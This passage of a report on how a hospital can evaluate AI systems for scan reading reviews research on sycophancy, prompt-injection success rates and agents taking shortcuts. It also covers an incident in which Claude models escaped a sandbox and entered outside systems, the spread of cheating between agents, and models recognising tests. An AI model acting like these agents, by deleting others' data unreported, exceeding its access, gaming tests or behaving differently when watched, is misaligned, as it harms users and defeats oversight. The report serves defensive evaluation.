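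The models resisted pressure less well on facts than on stereotypes. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. A scan reading is a factual claim, so the hospital should expect weaker resistance when a user disputes one.

For these four models, only 2% to 8% of the fact conversations started with a wrong answer, and those show ignorance rather than yielding. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge and may have favoured its own replies. A human who labelled 100 turns agreed with 88% of its verdicts. The strict definition of collapse probably makes the rates too low. In one conversation about a stereotype of thieves, the model advised a traveller to act as if everyone in the country were a threat, but this did not count as a collapse because the reply never asserted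 the stereotype. A scan report could fail in the same way by mentioning a possible collapse but recommending no follow-up.

Few doctors would argue for 25 turns, so the final figures describe an extreme case. But the way the user argues also matters. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 20% of fact conversations when the simulated user followed a fixed script of objections, and in 50% when the user adapted to its replies. A hospital that tests a model with a list of objections prepared in advance will probably underestimate the problem.

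Models weakened their position on 44.3% of the turns where the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 20.0% for appeals to logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering. Still, an exhausted colleague or a frightened relative is quite likely to argue this way, so the test should include both.

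### Yielding with the right answer still in the reasoning

When models gave in, their reasoning usually still contained the right answer, so there is less reason to expect longer reasoning to help. For the four models whose chain of thought was available, Tang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 check the reasoning at the moment of collapse. It found the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user that they weigh the cars. Its chain of thought had described agreeing as a lie and planned a correcting note, but the reply left the note out.

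A chain of thought does not always match the computation behind the answer, so this does not prove that the models had reached a better reading than the one they gave. It does suggest a simple safeguard. Where the provider shows the reasoning, a separate program can compare the reading in it with the one in the reply and alert someone if they differ. The hospital can also have the model record its reading before it sees anyone's opinion, and keep that first reading next to any revised one.

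A model that never changes its answer would be unsafe too, so the test should include conversations where the doctor is right and supplies new evidence, such as an earlier scan showing that the suspicious line is a skin fold. The hospital then counts the wrong answers the model adopted and the corrections it refused, and weighs each as it would any other error.

### Reasoning training and resistance to pressure

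The open model Olmo-3 7B allows a fairly direct comparison because its developers trained two versions from the same base, one to follow instructions and the other to also reason at length. Tang and colleagues found almost no difference on facts, where the instruction version collapsed in 90% of conversations by turn 25 and the reasoning version in 88%. On stereotypes, the reasoning version did worse, collapsing in 62% of conversations against 44% for the instruction version. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 questions.

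Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar result by another method. They showed a model a short moral story and wrote the model's first verdict for it, so that every model defended the same position. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark. For Olmo-3 7B, the difference was already 54 percentage points in the base model. Training the instruction version lowered it and training the reasoning version raised it, each by about 15 points or less.

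Most of the yielding was therefore present before either version learned to act as an assistant. The same was true of most of the 30 model histories that Huang and Cai followed, and later training raised the figure in some and lowered it in others. Both studies found that reasoning training did not make this model firmer. But they tested the same small model, and its two versions differ in more than reasoning, so the result may not hold for the large models a hospital would buy.

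Huang and Cai also found that models built from the same base gave in on different questions. For one model with 70 billion parameters, results from an earlier stage of its training identified 90% of the questions on which the finished model would give in most, while results from a sibling model identified only 50%. One version passing a test is therefore weak evidence about its sibling, even when their average scores are similar.

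### Reasoning effort and hostile input

Hostile input is text written to make a model do something its operator would not want. It can reach a hospital's system in a referral letter or a web page as well as in a user's message. Reasoning for longer might help a model notice that such text conflicts with its instructions. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that most kinds of hostile input succeeded less often when the company's o1 models reasoned for longer, though some kept working. Later that year, other researchers found that longer reasoning could make open models easier to mislead if an outsider could see the chain of thought.

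Comparisons between models do not settle whether reasoning makes a model more resistant to misuse. OpenAI credited reasoning for some of GPT-5's better resistance, but GPT-5 differed from earlier models in many other ways. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes a 2025 exercise in which the two companies tested each other's models. OpenAI's o3 resisted requests for harmful help best. Two models without reasoning training cooperated more often, but so did OpenAI's o4-mini, which is a reasoning model, so the ability to reason was clearly not enough by itself to match o3's resistance.

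Current models differ enormously in how well they resist hostile instructions. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including a test of agents that read material containing such instructions. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the instructions succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, were generally more vulnerable. A hospital might prefer one of these to keep patient data on its own computers, but it would then need other protection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a contest in which people sent more than 272,000 hostile inputs to 13 leading models. None of the models resisted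 them all.

The success rate per attempt greatly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 11.4% of attacks on the weakest model succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 84%. For the strongest model, at 0.3% per attempt, it would be about 4%. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that tests with one message and tests with several messages rank models in a different order. The hospital should therefore test with repeated attempts, at the effort level it has chosen. A higher effort level is a poor substitute for keeping outside text away from a system that can act on it.

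### How often agents take shortcuts

An agent can do harm directly, whereas a system that only answers questions can do harm only if someone believes a wrong answer. One way an agent can do harm is by taking a shortcut, meeting the measured goal in a way the designers did not intend. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A hospital agent told to clear a backlog of unread scans could similarly mark them all as read.

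Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
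| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Capability does not explain this order. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra in November, yet Fable took shortcuts about five times as often. GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, did almost as well. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic fill the top seven places, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability.

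The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own cybersecurity tests, concluding that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability", as quoted by The Decoder. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from 475 runs per model. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, with no clear trend.

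The rate can vary widely within one line of models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, although it is better at finding faults in software. Greater ability therefore neither prevents this behaviour nor makes it inevitable.

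Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 again did well, but it cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, compared with 4.1% on the other test. The next best model cheated 39% of the time, and models from three developers cheated at least 75% of the time. One of the CheatBench researchers says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

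An average can also hide where the shortcuts happen. A mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. If that scenario resembles the hospital's work, 20% is the relevant figure. The hospital should build scenarios from its own tasks. Each should include an honest way to finish or to report that the task is impossible, and a tempting way to appear to finish. Staff need to check the records to see what the agent did, because asking it is unreliable. UK AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

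### Why ability makes a shortcut more harmful

A weak agent that looks for a way around an obstacle usually fails, while a strong one may succeed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes shortcuts this year that take more steps, are more complex and look more deliberate than earlier ones. A hospital can account for this when it decides how heavily to weight each kind of failure. Suppose an older agent takes a shortcut in 10% of tasks but only skips a check, which is as bad as 5 deferrals. A newer agent takes one in only 2% of tasks but can alter patient records, which is as bad as 100 deferrals. The average harm per task is equivalent to 0.5 deferrals for the older agent and 2 for the newer one, so the newer agent does four times as much harm despite taking a fifth as many shortcuts.

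In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from that year in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It spent most of the session trying to register the accounts it needed, then published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed. One of those computers leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

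Anthropic at first treated the cases as mainly operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It now attributes them partly to recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also identifies biased reasoning as a fault. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the session separately, the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly done so only about 1% of the time. The company found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

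Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because these models were working on hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. But the way the model ignored its limits is relevant to any long task. Researchers replayed parts of the session and added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed. A rule at the start of the prompt may therefore become less effective over a night of work, so the hospital should enforce limits through access rights. For example, denying the agent permission to close requests would prevent it from closing them to improve its figures.

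Monitors that read the chain of thought have a similar gap. Anthropic tested new ones on the incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Capability did not determine these outcomes either. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 also broke into outside accounts, but it stopped as soon as it concluded that they were real. It may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most replays. A simulated version of the Mythos 5 case provides clearer evidence. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, though adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning.

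Even an agent that rarely takes shortcuts is likely to take one if it has enough opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, since agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of taking a shortcut at each of 100 independent opportunities, it has a 55% chance of taking at least one.

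### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Many deployments use several agents that read each other's work, and testing one agent alone does not cover how they behave together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

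Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would face several tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 7% of which cheated when working alone.

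In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats in the record (34%) still cheated.

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The same cheat spread far more when the record marked it as accepted, and adding one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. But a cheat in the record also shows agents a method that works, which may be why many copied rejected cheats. Vaid tested both the label and the method, and both seem to matter.

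Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem in those networks, so the spread can stop.

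Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied shortcuts from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show how often a hospital's agents would start cheating.

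They do suggest that the hospital should test its agents together, with one bad example planted in the shared record, and compare the result with how they behave alone. They also suggest that it should remove rejected work from that record instead of just labelling it. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning worked much less well once the record had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating.

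### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving in a test as it would at work, which is less certain if the model can tell the two apart. According to the Help Net Security article, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

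The low sandbox rate for Mythos 5.2 is therefore harder to interpret than the high rate for Mythos 5. Some of the improvement may be real and some may come from the model being better at recognising tests, and the figures do not separate the two. Suppose a hospital ran 500 scenarios and saw no shortcuts, but the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 96% of them. Only 20 runs would show how it behaves without voicing suspicion, and 20 clean runs cannot rule out a shortcut rate of about 14%. The model may have been suspicious in some of those 20 as well, since a model does not always write down what affects its answer.

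A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have held back in a real system. A model can also misjudge what a test is for. Forkast describes a test by the evaluator Apollo in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers were measuring, was completely wrong in about 70% of samples, and then chose a strategy that did not suit the test.

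The hospital can reduce the problem by making the test as much like real work as possible. It can replay past cases in a copy of its own software, with the usual instructions and clutter and nothing that looks like a puzzle. Where the chain of thought is visible, staff can compare runs where it mentions a possible test with runs where it doesn't. If shortcuts are more common in the runs that don't mention a test, the overall rate underestimates how often the model will take shortcuts in real use. Similar behaviour in both groups is mildly reassuring, but the access limits should not depend on it.

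## Testing the system together with its users

If a radiologist checks the system's readings before anyone acts on them, the number of errors that reach patients depends on how often the system is wrong and how often the radiologist notices. Suppose an older system misreads 5% of scans and the radiologist catches 60% of its mistakes. In 1,000 scans, it makes 50 mistakes and the radiologist corrects 30, leaving 20 (2%). A newer system misreads only 3%, but the radiologist has come to trust it and catches only 20% of its mistakes. It makes 30 mistakes and the radiologist corrects 6, leaving 24 (2.4%).

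The better system has led to worse results. Under the hospital's weighting, the four extra errors are as bad as 200 deferrals. The newer system is safer only if the radiologist catches more than a third of its mistakes.

People can also spoil a right reading. If e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that people catch and w is the share of its right readings that they wrongly change, then:

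joint error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The example sets w at zero. If the radiologist wrongly changed 1% of correct readings, the joint error rate would rise by almost one percentage point with either system. Testing the system alone does not measure c or w.

### Less practice for the hardest moments

Writing about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people tend to check automated systems badly. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual and have had less practice. Operators who have not been running the process also need time to get a feel for its current state.

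Operators also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge calls monitoring in this situation "an impossible task". The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice.

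Deferral can create the same problem in radiology. If the system clears the ordinary scans and passes on only the uncertain ones, radiologists get the hardest cases and lose the routine reading that maintains their skills.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better advice makes people less careful. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured each person's mathematical skill, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received advice from a system that was perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, or they received no advice. The instructions told them how accurate their system was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications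 that counted.

The table shows approximate results after the exclusion of 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system | Perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a difference much too large to be chance. The evidence that they also judged better is weaker. Their one-point lead in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, they scored about 7.4 against 7.2, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance.

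Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort, so people check only when the advice leaves enough doubt. A more accurate system leaves less doubt, so more of its mistakes go unchecked. In Dell'Acqua's model, joint accuracy is highest when the system is useless or perfect and lower in between. This result depends on the assumption that a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer, which was not true of these recruiters.

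The table also allows a rough estimate of how often recruiters caught errors, since every decision was a yes or a no. They rejected about half of the 85% system's wrong recommendations and more than nine in ten of the 75% system's. But they also rejected about 22% of the 85% system's correct recommendations and 31% of the 75% system's. Most of the wrong decisions in both groups therefore came from rejecting correct recommendations.

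Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson to Dell'Acqua's. Recruiters using the 85% system were right about 74% of the time, which is worse than the system alone, so Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the descriptions of the two systems differed by only a few words and a number. The loss of effort seems more likely to replicate.

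The case for removing people is weaker in a hospital, where the radiologist may know things the system does not. But that case is still a good reason to measure the system alone, people alone and the two together, instead of assuming that a human check helps.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers know which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians who use AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

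These figures show that experience reduces the effect without removing it. They do not predict error rates in a clinic, because a system that misleads this often would not stay in use and the readings had no consequences for patients. Another experiment in the review found that the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people take advice in general.

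A system can also mislead its users by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. For collapsed lungs, though, this error is the most worrying, because users see an unmarked scan whether the system has missed a collapse or correctly read a healthy scan.

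Training in AI does not fully protect physicians from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

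If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the average also includes physicians who never saw the bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

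Warning users when advice may be wrong may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light. The rating models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves.

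### Explanations and visible reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether showing users the model's reasoning helps them catch mistakes. Five groups of 25 high school graduates took part. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each group saw different material alongside the answers. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that each group accepted. The shares for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's other figures.

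| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full chain of thought made people much more willing to accept right answers and barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted, so their overall judgment improved. Only arguments on both sides made people accept fewer wrong answers. These results support a milder conclusion than the paper's, which is that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Each group judged fewer than 100 wrong answers, so gaps of a few points could be chance.

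In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI judgment each about a moral situation in a picture and asked whether the reasoning behind it contained an error. People flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of cases where the reasoning left out an important step. They also flagged 16% of cases with no error, so the 39% overstates how well they spotted omissions. Confident wording cut the odds of noticing an error by about 39%, while people's trust in the system stayed the same.

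People's trust was much more closely related to whether they agreed with the verdict than to the quality of the reasoning. A radiologist who already suspects a healthy lung may therefore read the system's reasons for "no collapse" uncritically. The most dangerous flaw in such a report is leaving something out, such as a faint line on the scan. However, this finding comes from moral judgments, which have no clear right answer, and radiologists may do better on scans.

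Neither study varied length alone. In the closest comparison, between the full chain of thought and its summary, the longer text made people more willing to accept answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. A hospital that raises reasoning effort and displays the longer text should test whether its staff react the same way.

### Skill after the system is switched off

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Margaret Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced detection AI in late 2021. Doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of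 examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

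A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
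|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian measure leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a loss of skill at finding tiny ones. The Polish doctors also kept switching between days with and without AI and may have come to expect its prompts, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether. It is therefore not established that routine use of AI causes a loss of skill, but hospitals should measure whether it does.

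### Where people with AI do better

The largest trial in the review by Sánchez, the Swedish MASAI trial, assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so radiologists using AI do not seem to have missed more cancers. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

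Results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. In a trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

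Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the task is narrow and the clinician can easily check the output. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it also fits the case of the recruiters, who could not verify a person's mathematical ability from a CV. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI supplied a whole rating, which is harder to check than a marked spot.

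Trials such as MASAI average results over all patients, including the many for whom the AI was right, while the wrong-advice experiments focus on cases where it was wrong. A system can improve the average and still make radiologists worse on the cases it misses. A hospital needs both figures because the missed cases may be the most severe.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a favourable result on a harder kind of task. Although general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, they made fewer errors overall when working with it. But a count that relies on doctors to report errors can miss the ones they overlook.

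How much time users have to check the system's output matters as much as the form of that output. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must be reliable as one organisation, and that nobody should deploy a system where the people cannot achieve this. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 events and got 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. A careful team could check each alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not. A radiologist covering a whole hospital alone at night is closer to the officer's position than to the team's.

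### Running a seeded-error test

To measure the catch rate, a hospital can plant known system errors among ordinary readings and count how many its staff correct. The safest way is to use past scans with confirmed diagnoses in a copy of the hospital's software, so that no patient depends on the result. The errors should include both missed collapses and false alarms, and they should be ones the chosen configuration made in earlier tests, because invented errors may be easier to notice.

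The hospital then compares radiologists alone, the system alone and the two together on similar scans. It assigns scans to these conditions at random, and the people who grade the readings should not know which condition each came from. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, describes both safeguards. No radiologist should see the same scan in two conditions, since remembering the first reading could affect the second.

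Planting errors more often than they occur at work shortens a test but makes it less realistic. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a machine's failure rate makes operators distrust it, and staff who meet an error on every third scan will check more carefully than they do at work. At a realistic error rate of 3%, 1,000 scans contain 30 errors, and a measured catch rate of 60% could reflect a true rate of about 40% to 80%. Narrowing this range to about 50% to 70% takes roughly 100 errors, or 3,300 scans. Twenty radiologists could share these scans, each reading about 165 with about five errors.

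The test conditions should also resemble real work. Staff need a few weeks with a new system before the test, because trust takes time to build, and sessions should last as long as a normal shift so that attention has time to fade. The hospital should tell staff that it runs such tests but not which sessions contain planted errors, because people look harder when they know they are being tested.

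For each configuration, the hospital records how many planted errors staff corrected, how many correct readings they changed to wrong ones, and how long they took. It applies its own weights to the remaining errors and counts large collapses separately. It can then repeat the test with the chain of thought hidden, with arguments for and against the reading, or with the radiologist's own reading recorded before the system's appears. Recording the radiologist's reading first takes extra time and could cancel much of the workload saving, so it may suit urgent or doubtful scans better than the whole queue.

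If staff catch hardly any errors, the hospital should not count their review as a safeguard. It can change how the system presents its readings, give staff more time, or choose a configuration whose error rate is acceptable without their review. The radiologists should also keep reading some scans without the system, much as Bainbridge proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. This keeps their skill in use and lets the hospital check whether it is declining.

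## Picking a setting and keeping it under review

Once the hospital has tested each configuration, it can compare them on one scale by counting each error as 50 and each deferral as 1. The table shows invented results for three configurations on the same 1,000 scans.

| Configuration | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, low effort | 800 | 50 | 150 | 2,650 |
| Large model, medium effort | 900 | 20 | 80 | 1,080 |
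| Large model, maximum effort | 920 | 40 | 40 | 2,040 |

The large model at maximum effort reads the most scans correctly (92%), but it is not the best choice. Compared with medium effort, it defers 40 fewer scans and gets 20 more right and 20 more wrong. The extra errors add 1,000 to the cost, while the avoided deferrals save only 40. A hospital that picked the setting with the highest share of right answers would nearly double its cost.

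### How the ranking changes with the cost of an error

The ranking changes if an error matters less. The next table still counts each deferral as 1 and adds the option of sending every scan to a radiologist.

| Option | Error costs 1 | Error costs 5 | Error costs 20 | Error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, low effort | 200 | 400 | 1,150 | 2,650 |
| Large model, medium effort | 100 | 180 | 480 | 1,080 |
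| Large model, maximum effort | 80 | 240 | 840 | 2,040 |
| Radiologist reads all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Maximum effort is cheapest only when an error costs less than 2. Medium effort is cheapest between 2 and 46, and above 46 the hospital does better without the system. The small model is never cheapest, because it makes more errors and defers more scans than the large model at either setting.

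These costs leave out the price of running the model, which is the usual reason for choosing a small one. Suppose a deferral costs the hospital $20 in staff time and delay. The small model would then be a better choice than medium effort only if it saved more than $2 per scan in running costs with errors weighted at 1, or more than $31 with errors weighted at 50.

At the hospital's own weight of 50, medium effort has a slightly worse (higher) weighted total than having a radiologist read everything. Two fewer errors would reverse that, so the hospital has reason to check whether using the model differently could prevent them. The comparison also changes at night, when a deferral counts as 5. Medium effort then totals 1,400, compared with 5,000 for sending everything to the radiologist.

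### Routing each case by difficulty

The hospital could use a router, a program that chooses a model or an effort level for each scan. In the earlier effort test, low effort on easy scans and maximum effort on hard ones would have left 17 errors instead of 20. But the router has to recognise a hard scan before the model answers, and current routers are bad at this.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. They compared each one with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, weighted so that the average cost was the same. No router beat the random choice, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The routers' choices had little to do with how hard a question was. In five settings, questions that needed longer answers, which were usually harder, tended to go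 to cheaper models.

The researchers blame the usual way of scoring routers, which rewards accuracy for money. Suppose a model of ability θ has a chance σ(θ − d) of answering a question of difficulty d, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The gain from using a stronger model is then:

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

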